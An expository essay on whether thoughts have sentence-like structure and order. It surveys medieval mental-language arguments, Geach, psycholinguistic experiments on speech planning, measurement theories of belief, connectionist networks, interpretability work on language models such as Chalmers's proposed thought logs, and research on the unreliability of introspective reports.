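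Peter took the true sentence "Every whiteness is a quality" and swapped its terms, which gives the falsehood "Every quality is a whiteness". If mental sentences consist of concepts, both contain the same four: every, whiteness, is and quality. Written and spoken sentences can differ in the order of their words, in space or in time. But the soul is not spatial, so its concepts have no spatial order, and Gregory and Peter held that the intellect can form a whole judgement at once, so they need not have an order in time either. Without an order to distinguish them, the two mental sentences would be one, and it would be both true and false. Gregory and Peter concluded that a simple mental sentence does not have concepts as parts. Peter made an exception for sentences joined by "and", "or" or "if", which he thought did have parts.

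Ockham had already asked how the mind distinguishes "every animal is a white thing" from "every white thing is an animal", according to The Logic Museum's introduction to his commentary on Aristotle's *De Interpretatione*. One answer is to mark each concept for its role. Latin does this with word endings. *Anna Marcum docuit* and *Marcum Anna docuit* both mean that Anna taught Marcus, because the ending *-um* marks Marcus as the one she taught. A later, anonymous medieval commentator reported the view that every term in a mental sentence carries a sign that makes it the subject or the predicate. Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply a name by a role, do much the same. Spade thinks that marking roles answers the argument, but only by making the mental language more complicated than Ockham probably intended. This answer is also open to an objection that Peter Geach, a British logician,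 made in 1957. Geach, quoted in Spade's *Synonymy and Equivocation in Ockham's Mental Language* (1980), objected that Ockham merely transferred features of Latin grammar to the mental language and then treated this as an explanation of the Latin.

Gregory and Peter had a further argument, about how concepts are bound together in a judgment. Suppose a man has the concepts of Socrates, being and mortality in mind but affirms nothing, and then judges that Socrates is mortal. They could not see what would have changed in the concepts. If a further act joins them, that act seems to be another ingredient, and something would have to join it to the others. Spade suggests avoiding this problem by treating the mental "is" as the act of joining the other two concepts, not as an ingredient. It therefore cannot occur without them, unlike the word "is", which anyone can say alone.

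A modern reader may doubt that a mind has no spatial arrangement, since brains and computers have one. But any system that holds all the parts of a thought at once still needs some way to bind them together, and that need not correspond to anything in the word order.

### Geach's argument

In *Mental Acts* (1957), Geach gave his own reasons for denying that thoughts unfold like sentences. Soteriou quotes the main passage in *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*. The argument runs as follows, with one unstated step added.

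1. The words of a spoken sentence occur one after another, and so do mental images of the words.
2. A judgement exists only if the thinker grasps its whole content together.
3. If a judgement were a series of ideas that occurred one after another, as the words do, the thinker would never grasp its whole content together.
4. So a judgement is not a series of ideas.

Geach also drew the stronger conclusion that a judgement has no duration and only a loose connection with physical time. He accepted Norman Malcolm's remark that a mental image could last for as long as a beetle took to crawl across a table, but he thought it nonsense to say that anyone "was thinking" a given thought throughout the crawl. He was arguing against James, whom he took to believe that the thought about the pack of cards goes through phases in which bits of it correspond to successive words, including "the" and "of".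 This is unfair to James, who said that every phase is a thought of the whole. They actually disagreed about whether a single thought can last and change.

The claim that words come one after another is accurate enough for the argument. In *Thought and Time*, McGinn reports that silently saying "Monogamous marriage is doomed to failure" takes him about two seconds. But speech can convey some things simultaneously. Vygotsky quotes Dostoevsky's account of six drunken workmen who conducted an argument with one unprintable noun, using tone of voice to convey scorn, doubt, indignation and delight. Signers can use both hands and the face at the same time. These exceptions support Diderot's idea that the sequence comes from the means of expression.

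The view depends mainly on the claim that a judgement requires its whole content at once. Soteriou supports this claim by asking what half a judgement would be. Someone who stops on the way to the shops has walked part of the way. But if a woman about to judge that Ann taught Ben is interrupted when she has only thought of Ann, she has not started that judgement any more than she has started the judgement that Ann is ill. Soteriou concludes that "judge", like "notice", names an event that is over as soon as it begins, namely the acquisition of a belief.

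That may be right about the verb and still show little about how the belief came about. Winning a race is instantaneous even though running it takes time. Similarly, a person might put together the content of a judgement one idea after another, over half a second, and judge only at the end. McGinn considers the possibility that thoughts form too quickly for anyone to notice the sequence. He replies that a thought may take time to form without being assembled in order. To him, a thought of the form "this and that" seems to join two things from the start, not only once the "and" arrives. But he is relying on how thinking seems, which is weak evidence about a process that may be too fast to notice.

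The unstated third premise is the most doubtful, because it bases a claim about the timing of whatever carries a content on the thinker's grasp of that content. Soteriou explains how a state can depend on events that unfold over time with the example of a liquid, which has a temperature at noon only because its molecules are moving during some period around noon. If grasping a content is like that, a person can grasp all of it at noon through brain activity that occurs in stages. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Phenomenology* (2015) adds that continuous brain processes could produce a series of separate thoughts, perhaps one each time the activity passed a threshold, while separate brain events could sustain one lasting thought. The post accepts that the parts of a thought occur together, but argues that thoughts could still belong to a stream of the kind James described.

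Geach's argument therefore supports a claim about content. It allows, but does not require, a vehicle whose parts are all present together, such as a tensor product or the "continuous thoughts" that some language models use instead of words to reason.

Another reply to Geach is that thinking is obviously a process, since supposing, calculating and wondering all take time. *On the Processuality of Thought* (2018), which defends him, distinguishes thinking about a question from judging. A person can think about a problem for half an hour, break off for breakfast and resume, but the judgements she makes along the way do not last for any part of that time. On this view, the woman who multiplied 17 by 24 can correctly report that she had 340 before 408, because those were different judgements, but not that she thought of 17 before 20 within the judgement that their product is 340. Dillard (2024),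 in *Out of the Ordinary*, rejects Geach's claim that thinking has no measurable time. Geach needed that claim to argue that thinking is not a physical activity, but the distinction between a calculation and its steps does not depend on it.

### When a thought occurs and what time it represents

In "Time and the Observer" (1992), Daniel Dennett and the neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne distinguished the time at which a brain represents an event, which is a property of the vehicle, from the time at which it represents the event as happening, which is part of the content. The sentence "Ben left after Ann arrived" mentions Ben's departure first but places it second. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that a brain can likewise represent the later of two events first.

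Their main example was an experiment on apparent motion. A red spot appears for 150 milliseconds, the screen is blank for 50 milliseconds, and then a green spot appears for 150 milliseconds a short distance away. People report a single moving spot that turns from red to green about halfway across. The brain has no information about the green until the second spot appears, so it must represent the change of colour after that. Yet people experience the change as happening earlier, while the spot was still moving. People can therefore correctly report the order in which events seemed to happen without revealing the order in which their brains represented them.

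James had made the related point that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. To think of one event as following another, a person has to think of both together. So a thought with the content "first 340, then 68" could have all its parts present at once, while a thought with no order in its content could depend on a rapid series of brain events. Dennett and Kinsbourne also denied that there is any one place in the brain where contents arrive and become conscious. If they are right, there may be no exact answer to whether every part of a thought was conscious at the same instant. But their examples involve fractions of a second, so they give no reason to doubt a person who says she worked out one product some seconds before another.

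### What speakers have ready before they speak

Wundt and Paul disagreed about how much a speaker has in mind when she begins a sentence, and experiments can address this more directly than arguments about judgement can. Many psychologists start from the model in Willem Levelt's *Speaking* (1989), in which a speaker forms a message, finds words and a grammatical structure for it, and then prepares the sounds. In *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech* (2020), Ray Jackendoff puts linear order in the sound structure and treats the structure of meaning as independent of it. In one of his examples, a waiter says "The ham sandwich over in the corner wants more coffee". The message is about a person, who appears nowhere in the words, and the waiter need not have settled whether he means the person who ordered the sandwich or the one eating it. David Lobina, replying to Jackendoff,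 warns against taking Levelt's model too simply, because speech is full of false starts and people probably do not stop thinking while they talk.

Levelt also studied how people describe things that have no order of their own. In the early 1980s, he asked people to describe networks of coloured dots joined by lines so that a listener could draw them. Speakers usually moved from a dot to one connected to it. When a path ended, they went back to the most recent junction with an undescribed branch. At a junction, they tended to take the simpler branch first. If one branch has one dot and the other has four, a speaker who starts with the shorter branch has to remember the junction while describing one dot instead of four. Charlotte Linde and William Labov had found something similar in 1975, when they asked New Yorkers to describe the layout of their apartments. About 97 per cent of the descriptions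 took the form of a tour through the rooms rather than a map.

Neither a network nor an apartment has a first part, so the order in these descriptions comes from the speaker's need to keep track and to be understood. To choose the simpler branch, the speaker must also have some grasp of both branches before describing either. This partly supports Diderot's picture, but a person who describes her apartment from memory may recall the rooms in the order of the tour, in which case her words follow the order of her thinking.

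Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock tested Wundt's theory in "What the Eyes Say About Speaking" (2000). They recorded speakers' eye movements as the speakers described line drawings of simple events, such as a mouse squirting a turtle with water. Other people looked at the same drawings without describing them, and some of these had to find the character being acted on. Within about 300 milliseconds, the speakers' eye movements had begun to distinguish the characters by their part in the event, much as the eye movements of people looking for the acted-on character did. Speakers began talking after about 1.7 seconds on average. They typically looked at each character roughly 900 milliseconds before naming it, and their eyes followed the order of mention even when the researchers reversed the drawing. Griffin and Bock concluded that speakers quickly grasp who is doing what to whom and then find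 the words one at a time, as Wundt had said.

Antje Meyer's 1996 experiments with Dutch speakers also support this view. Her participants described pairs of objects in sentences like "the arrow is next to the bag" while they heard a distracting word. A word related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence, but a word that sounded similar sped it up only if it resembled the first noun. Speakers seem to have chosen both nouns before they began, but prepared the sound of only the first. Slips of the tongue also fit this account. A person who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar" must have had "briefcase" available before its proper place in the sentence.

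Other experiments favour Paul's view. Lila Gleitman and colleagues (2007) flashed a small square, too briefly for most people to notice, where one of the characters in a picture was about to appear. The flash drew speakers' eyes there and made them more likely to begin the sentence with that character. They could describe the same event as "The man is chasing the dog" or "The dog is fleeing from the man". Sarah Brown-Schmidt and Michael Tanenhaus (2006) showed people displays in which the object to name had a larger or smaller counterpart. Speakers who noticed the counterpart early tended to put the size before the noun, as in "the small triangle". Those who noticed it late tended to add the size after the noun, because their message was still incomplete when they began to speak.

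How much of a sentence speakers plan in advance therefore seems to depend on the circumstances, and neither Wundt nor Paul was right about every sentence. The picture studies also make it easier for speakers to plan as Wundt described, because the experimenter shows them the whole event at once. Eye movements show when a speaker takes in information and when she uses it, but not whether her brain represented the mouse, the squirting and the turtle together or in quick succession during those first 300 milliseconds.

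The grammar of a language may affect the order in which its speakers think. Elisabeth Norcliffe, Agnieszka Konopka and colleagues (2015) compared speakers of Dutch with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico whose sentences often begin with the verb. When a sentence in either language began with the subject, speakers mostly looked at one character and then the other. When a Tzeltal sentence began with the verb, they first attended to the relation between the characters. In both cases, speakers looked at things in the order they mentioned them, apparently because they were preparing to say the words in that order.

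## The view that a sentence measures a state without copying it

The parts of a speaker's sentence may be poor evidence about the parts of her thoughts if the order of her words is poor evidence about the order of those thoughts. A thermometer reading of 38 can give a child's temperature correctly even though nothing in the child corresponds to the digits 3 and 8. On the measurement view, "Ann taught Ben" can likewise give the content of a speaker's belief correctly whether or not anything in her head corresponds to "Ann", "taught" or "Ben".

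*Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), a survey by the philosopher Robert Matthews, traces the idea to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Paul Churchland, Donald Davidson and others began to compare belief reports with statements of length or temperature. Churchland did so in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). Matthews gives the fullest version of the idea in *The Measure of Mind* (2007).

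### Three rods

Let rods A, B and C be 5, 7 and 12 centimetres long, and write *L*(*x*) for the number that goes with rod *x*. The numbers preserve two relations among the rods:

*x* is at least as long as *y* exactly when *L*(*x*) ≥ *L*(*y*);

*L*(*x* and *y* laid end to end) = *L*(*x*) + *L*(*y*).

Since 5 + 7 = 12, anyone who knows the numbers can predict that A and B laid end to end will be as long as C.

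C would measure 12 whether it was a single piece of steel or six short pieces glued together, so these measurements don't describe the inside of a rod. The number 7 is prime, 12 is not, and the numeral "12" has two digits, but nothing about B or C corresponds to these facts. In millimetres, the lengths are 50, 70 and 120, so B's number is no longer prime, but C is still 2.4 times as long as A. On the map of Alford, Brill and Cray, the parts of one representation matched the parts of one landscape. Here each number as a whole corresponds to a whole rod, and the match is between the collection of numbers and the collection of rods.

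Davidson makes the same point about weight in "What Is Present to the Mind?" (1989). In the time of William I, a pound weighed as much as 240 pennies, and a penny as much as 32 grains of wheat. In principle, people could say everything they want about weight using such comparisons. Numbers are a convenient way to keep track of these comparisons, but nobody thinks a number is part of the object being weighed.

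### From rods to beliefs

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, set out the parallel with beliefs. Laws of physics use relations among numbers. For example, an object with mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Everyday psychology has rough laws that use relations among propositions. For example, someone who hopes that *p* and discovers that *p* is pleased that *p*. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q* unless she is confused or distracted.

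Suppose a woman believes that Ann taught Ben, and that if Ann taught Ben then Ann knows his handwriting. Anyone who knows these two sentences can predict that she also believes Ann knows Ben's handwriting, much as someone who knows that two rods have lengths 5 and 7 can predict a total length of 12. If the woman also wants to know whether Ben wrote an unsigned letter, she will probably show it to Ann. The report "she believes that Ann taught Ben" therefore places her state among other possible states by its logical consequences and its effects. These predictions are less reliable than those about rods because people often miss the consequences of what they believe.

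This view raises the question of why belief reports have parts. Davidson answered it in criticising Churchland, who had treated the words after "believes" as a kind of adverb describing how a person believes. Davidson objected that people understand new belief reports because they know the words in them, and that nobody had explained how such a long adverb could get its meaning from its words. He concluded that a report does relate the believer to an object, which the words after "believes" specify, but that only the person giving the report has to be able to identify that object. Sebastian, for example, may believe that Naples is north of San Francisco without knowing a word of English. On this account, a report needs parts so that listeners can understand it, and would need them even if the belief had none.

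Matthews mainly argues against what he calls the Received View, which holds that having a belief means having an explicit inner representation with a particular role in the mind's computations. In a chapter called *Troubles with the Received View*, he argues that there is only weak support for the claim that this view best explains thought and behaviour. He adds that the computational theories its defenders cite either do not presuppose the view or have little evidence for the parts that do. Beliefs could still be inner sentences, just as a rod that measures 12 may consist of twelve equal pieces, but the evidence for this would have to come from something other than the grammar of belief reports.

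### A network without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small network to show what a mind without separate beliefs could be like. They argued that in everyday psychology, beliefs are distinct states, each with its own content and effects. On this view, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used.

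The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Ramsey and his co-authors trained it on ten true propositions and six false ones about dogs, cats and fish. Each proposition was a string of 16 digits, in which the first eight stood for the animal and the rest for what it has. "Dogs have fur", for instance, was 11000011 00001111. A standard learning procedure adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

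If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size stores what it has learned in 68 connection strengths and five biases (constants added to a unit's input). Every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. No group of them is the belief that dogs have fur. The researchers then trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from the first network's in many places, but none of the differences could be singled out as the new belief.

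Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks of this kind turned out to be the best account of human memory, and not just of the hardware that carries it out, then beliefs would not exist, just as phlogiston does not. They did not claim that human memory works this way.

Much of their result is to be expected on the measurement view. Two bags with quite different contents can each weigh a kilo, and two networks whose connections differ throughout can both count as believing that dogs have fur. The researchers objected that such networks share no feature of their units and connections that a scientific law could mention. The bags do share a physical property, their mass, whereas the networks may share only their responses. Clouseau is a harder case, because measuring his whole state does not settle which of two beliefs led him to his conclusion.

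Critics replied that separate beliefs might appear at a higher level of description. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, so that no one could find it by looking at the hardware, yet a user can delete that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden system of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

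One candidate was the pattern of activity in the hidden units, since each proposition produced its own pattern. They answered that people keep their beliefs for years, even while asleep, whereas the network has only one pattern at a time. Another candidate was the network's standing disposition to produce each pattern. They answered that nobody could separate these dispositions from one another or say which one was at work on a given occasion. The tensor product experiments examined only current activations, so they do not show whether a network's weights store each belief separately.

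Other philosophers questioned whether everyday psychology makes the assumption at all. Bogdan (2015) describes it as a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular design of the mind. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that everyday psychology could be true even if such networks do not support it, just as tables exist even though quantum physics does not mention them.

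Later experiments on language models give the critics some support. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes work from 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the model GPT-J. GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in different places to see which brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. Retraining that layer made the model say "Rome", and the model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

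This looks like changing one belief, which Ramsey and colleagues thought impossible in their own network. But the change did not work in reverse, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The method also seems to depend on particular words, because the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would not be limited in these ways, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

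### Logging what a model believes and wants

Chalmers proposes that researchers explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. He argues that they need to identify whole propositions, not only the active concepts, because a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, since predicting a war is very different from wanting one.

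Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log. A second system would use facts about a model's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings, to list the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers takes a format for the entries from a 1974 paper by Lewis about interpreting a man called Karl. Each entry gives the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition. The sentence may be in the interpreter's language, even if Karl doesn't know that language.

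The log therefore works much like a series of thermometer readings. Chalmers says that the log does not require a language of thought, and that a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. He counts a mouse's map-like representation of places as an attitude in an extended sense, because it can be right or wrong about where things are. He also includes a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. An English sentence in the log could identify any of these states, whatever the state's format. Some contents might not fit into any existing language, and the log would need new notation for them.

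A bare list of attitudes would not show which of his beliefs Clouseau used. Chalmers suggests adding a reason log, which links earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce, and a mechanism log, which identifies the parts of the model responsible. The log would then record process as well as content, but these additions would be much harder to build.

Chalmers expects the project to take decades. A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so researchers would have to select the active or important ones. They also lack an agreed theory of what determines what a state is about. Some theories explain this by information, meaning what the state reliably occurs with, and others by use, meaning what the state leads the system to do. Information works well for seeing an edge but less well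 for thinking about democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. And if what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings, as many philosophers think, a complete record of the system's computation would still leave some contents undecided.

Existing methods also have practical limits. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the state of an Othello board from the activations of a network that plays the game. When they changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. But they could train the probes only because they knew where the pieces were, and such knowledge is much harder to get outside a game. Each proposition also needed its own probe. The probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, which combine a name with a country, partly solve this problem, but only for a few kinds of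 statement. Methods that find concepts without a predefined list don't yet show how the concepts combine into propositions. Most of this work concerns something like belief, so goals still mostly can't be measured.

### Whether an index can explain anything

The main objection to the measurement view is about how beliefs cause actions. Suppose the woman shows the letter to Ann because she believes that Ann taught Ben. If "Ann taught Ben" is only an index for her state, as 12 is for a rod, the sentence does not seem to explain why that state led her to Ann rather than someone else.

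A defender can answer that the number 60 identifies a property of bath water at 60 degrees, and that this property, not the number, makes the water scald. Crane (1990), in *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions*, argued that beliefs are different because they have no unit of measurement. A bag of sugar weighs 1 in kilos and 2.2 in pounds, and both numbers are equally correct. Similarly, "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" can both identify the same belief. But both sentences express the same proposition, and a belief with a different proposition would be a different belief, because it would be true under different conditions. For Crane, having a belief is therefore more like being a son, which relates a person to one particular father. If he is right, it is still unclear how a relation to an abstract object like a proposition can cause behavior.

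Davidson supplies a good reply with an example he used for a related purpose in "The Myth of the Subjective". Skin is sunburned only if the sun burned it. The same damage from a sunlamp is not sunburn, so the relation to the sun is essential and involves no choice of unit. Yet sunburn is a condition of the skin, and it hurts because of the damage there. Similarly, a proposition may be essential to making a state the belief it is, even though neither the proposition nor any part of it causes the state or results from it.

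This answers Crane, but a supporter of Fodor could ask why the index works so well. The effects of beliefs follow the logical relations among sentences closely enough for people to predict one another every day. Inner sentences would explain that, and the measurement view offers no rival explanation. According to *Robert Matthews*, Rutgers' profile of the philosopher, he treats the attitudes themselves as dispositions and uses measurement theory to explain the words that attribute them. Fragility explains why a dropped glass broke, since a sturdier glass would have survived, but it leaves open what makes the glass fragile. People also relied on thermometers long before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. So "because she believes that Ann taught Ben" can correctly explain what the woman did, whether the mechanism turns out to be inner sentences, a map, or something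 like the 73 numbers in the network.

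## The view that reports are interpretations made afterwards

A belief report can be reliable in the way a thermometer is only if the speaker's state influences her words much as temperature moves the mercury. On the interpretive view, the state often has little influence. When someone asks the woman why she showed the letter to Ann, she works out an answer from what she knows about the situation and about people in general, much as a friend who had watched her would. She says, "I believed that Ann taught Ben, so I thought she would know his handwriting." Her answer has a reason, a "so" and a conclusion because explanations have that form. Whatever happened in her before she picked up the letter may not have had that form at all.

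Supporters of this view make a claim about where such reports come from. They accept that the reports can be true, just as a friend's guess can be.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, citing instead qualities such as the knit, weave or sheerness. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

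Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They could only guess at its cause, which may have been shoppers' habit of holding off on choosing the first things they see.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated his accent and appearance as more irritating, although these were the same in both versions. They insisted that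 his accent and appearance had made them dislike him, which was apparently the reverse of what had happened.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain why they felt or acted as they did, they judge what would be a plausible cause rather than remember the process. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be relying on his knowledge that people enjoy parties for this reason, after checking that the people he most dislikes were not there.

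If that is right, an observer who knows only the general situation should identify what influenced a person's judgment as accurately as that person does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a long job application. Five facts varied between versions, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each fact had influenced their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but observers given only a brief description of each fact did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of her likability, sympathy and flexibility, the women's correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, a standard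 that some tests of introspection in language models also use.

### What comparing groups can show

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that prevented participants from knowing them. In the detergent study, for example, if the word pairs raised the rate of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who gave those answers after learning the pairs would have given them anyway. A student who explained his answer by saying "My mother uses Tide" may therefore have been right. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon pointed out that people cannot remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they did not compare the two groups in their own thinking.

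This objection defends many of the explanations people gave, but not their denials. Someone who picked the stockings on the right could not have known that their position had not affected her choice.

Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the job-application study, they found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own processes. The original correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The agreement between participants and observers, which was supposed to show that both relied on the same general beliefs, fell below this threshold, at 0.84 for sympathy and 0.77 for flexibility. The correlation of 0.14 is equally poor evidence that the women had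 no insight at all.

Agreement between participants and observers is also hard to interpret. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that it confounds the test. A participant might remember what influenced her while an observer correctly imagines it, and their answers would match even though only the participant had access to the process.

A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process. Suppose a woman looks along the row and chooses the last pair because its knit seems finer. The pair's position may have caused that impression, but "the knit seemed finer" would still correctly report the thought that led to her choice. The experiment cannot show whether she had that thought before she chose or came up with it when the interviewer asked. The article also argues that people in the study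 were reasoning and looking back, which it distinguishes from introspection. That is a fair point about the word "introspection", but most everyday explanations also come from reasoning and looking back.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided the problem with groups by having each participant explain a choice that he or she had not made. An experimenter showed the participant photographs of two faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over that photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings,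 although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, so the shoppers explained their choice while sampling the variety they had rejected. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas that smelled of mango and Pernod, they missed at least half.

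Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. According to the same article, explanations of swapped faces were no different from explanations of real choices in emotion, detail or confidence. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the wording more closely in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, using features such as certainty, specificity and complexity, and again found no significant difference.

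The fact that people make up explanations when someone has tampered with their choice doesn't show that they do so when nobody has. A person who keeps the face she chose may remember why she liked it, while a person given the wrong face looks for reasons in the photograph, and both may say "She has a nice smile". Comparing the two kinds of report does show that a confident, detailed and well-organised report can be wrong about the process it describes, so these qualities are not evidence of accuracy. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, see a similar mismatch between report and process in language models, one of which added two numbers by an unusual method but described the method taught in schools.

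### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but attributed them to asking the wrong questions at the wrong time. On their model, a person can report what she is attending to because it is in short-term memory. If it is already in words, she only has to say it. If it is an image, she has to find words for it, which takes some effort but shouldn't change the course of her thinking. If an experimenter asks for her reasons, she may have to infer them because she never attended to them.

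Their example resembles that of the woman who multiplied 17 by 24. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 holds in mind, at various points, the 45, the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the answer 765, and she can report these. But if she adds 3 and 4 along the way, she recalls the sum directly, so there are no steps to report. With practice she can report fewer steps, because a process that becomes automatic no longer leaves its intermediate results in short-term memory.

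Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people often know such intermediate results, but they warned against mistaking them for the process. They asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

How a question is asked also affects what the answer can show. If an experimenter asks "Did you work out 17 times 20 first?", the woman can say yes without remembering anything. If she says "340" as she works, it is much harder to explain the number without assuming she had it in mind. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people sorted cards and said beforehand where each card would go. In 34,408 trials, they did something else only 11 times. However, stating a plan and then following it is easier than explaining a preference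 for a face.

The approach works only if talking does not change the thinking. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining their thoughts improved performance, and all kinds of speaking tended to slow people down. So asking people to explain their thoughts apparently makes them think in ways they otherwise would not. Even if thinking aloud leaves people's thinking undisturbed, they could still describe it badly or leave most of it out.

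At best, thinking aloud gives the order in which things came to a person's attention and some of the steps towards the answer. Ericsson and Simon explicitly did not assume that a description reflects the internal structure of the process, or even of the information the person was attending to. They treated the words, like eye movements, as behaviour for a theory to explain.

### Interpreting oneself

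Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own sensations, plans and evaluations. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know even their current judgements and decisions only by interpretation.

On his theory, people work out their own thoughts using the same mental faculty that they use to work out what others think from what they do and say. This faculty receives only sensory information, including sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, and never a judgement itself. When a woman silently says "Ann taught Ben", she hears the sentence inwardly and takes it to express a judgement, as she would if someone else had said it. She is usually right because she has more evidence about herself than about other people. She doesn't notice the interpretation because it is fast, and because the faculty relies on the assumption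 that people know their own thoughts directly.

One of Carruthers's examples is a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers flashed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, which could read it but could not speak, and he got up. When they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the word. He seemed unaware that he was guessing. The case shows that interpretation can feel like direct knowledge. Carruthers needs a further argument for his larger claim that everything that feels like direct knowledge is interpretation, and he argues that a separate faculty for self-knowledge would explain nothing more.

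His theory is compatible with a language of thought, and in earlier work he argued that even honeybees have thoughts with recombinable parts. If he is right about both, the sentence "Ann taught Ben" could match a judgement part for part, but the speaker could not tell this by introspection.

Dennett proposed a way to use reports without first settling how accurate they are. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he recommends that researchers record what a person says, interpret it as an expression of what she believes, and leave open whether the belief is true. He compares this to reading fiction, where readers can agree about where Sherlock Holmes lives without supposing that he existed. When a shopper says she chose the stockings for their knit, the datum is that she believes this, and researchers then look for whatever made her believe it. They may find a process in her that fits her description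 well enough to make it true. Critics object that people's experiences are data as well as their beliefs about them. Dennett's caution is useful for questions about structure whichever side is right, because the form of a sentence is at first evidence only of what the speaker believes about her state.

### Thoughts without words

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected reports that seem to test this caution. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random several times a day, and they note what they were experiencing at that moment. Soon afterwards, an interviewer helps them describe it in detail. Some say they were thinking something definite without words, images or any other symbols. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, report that these thoughts made up 22 per cent of all samples, but a quarter of the participants had none, while others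 had them in as many as 80 per cent of their samples.

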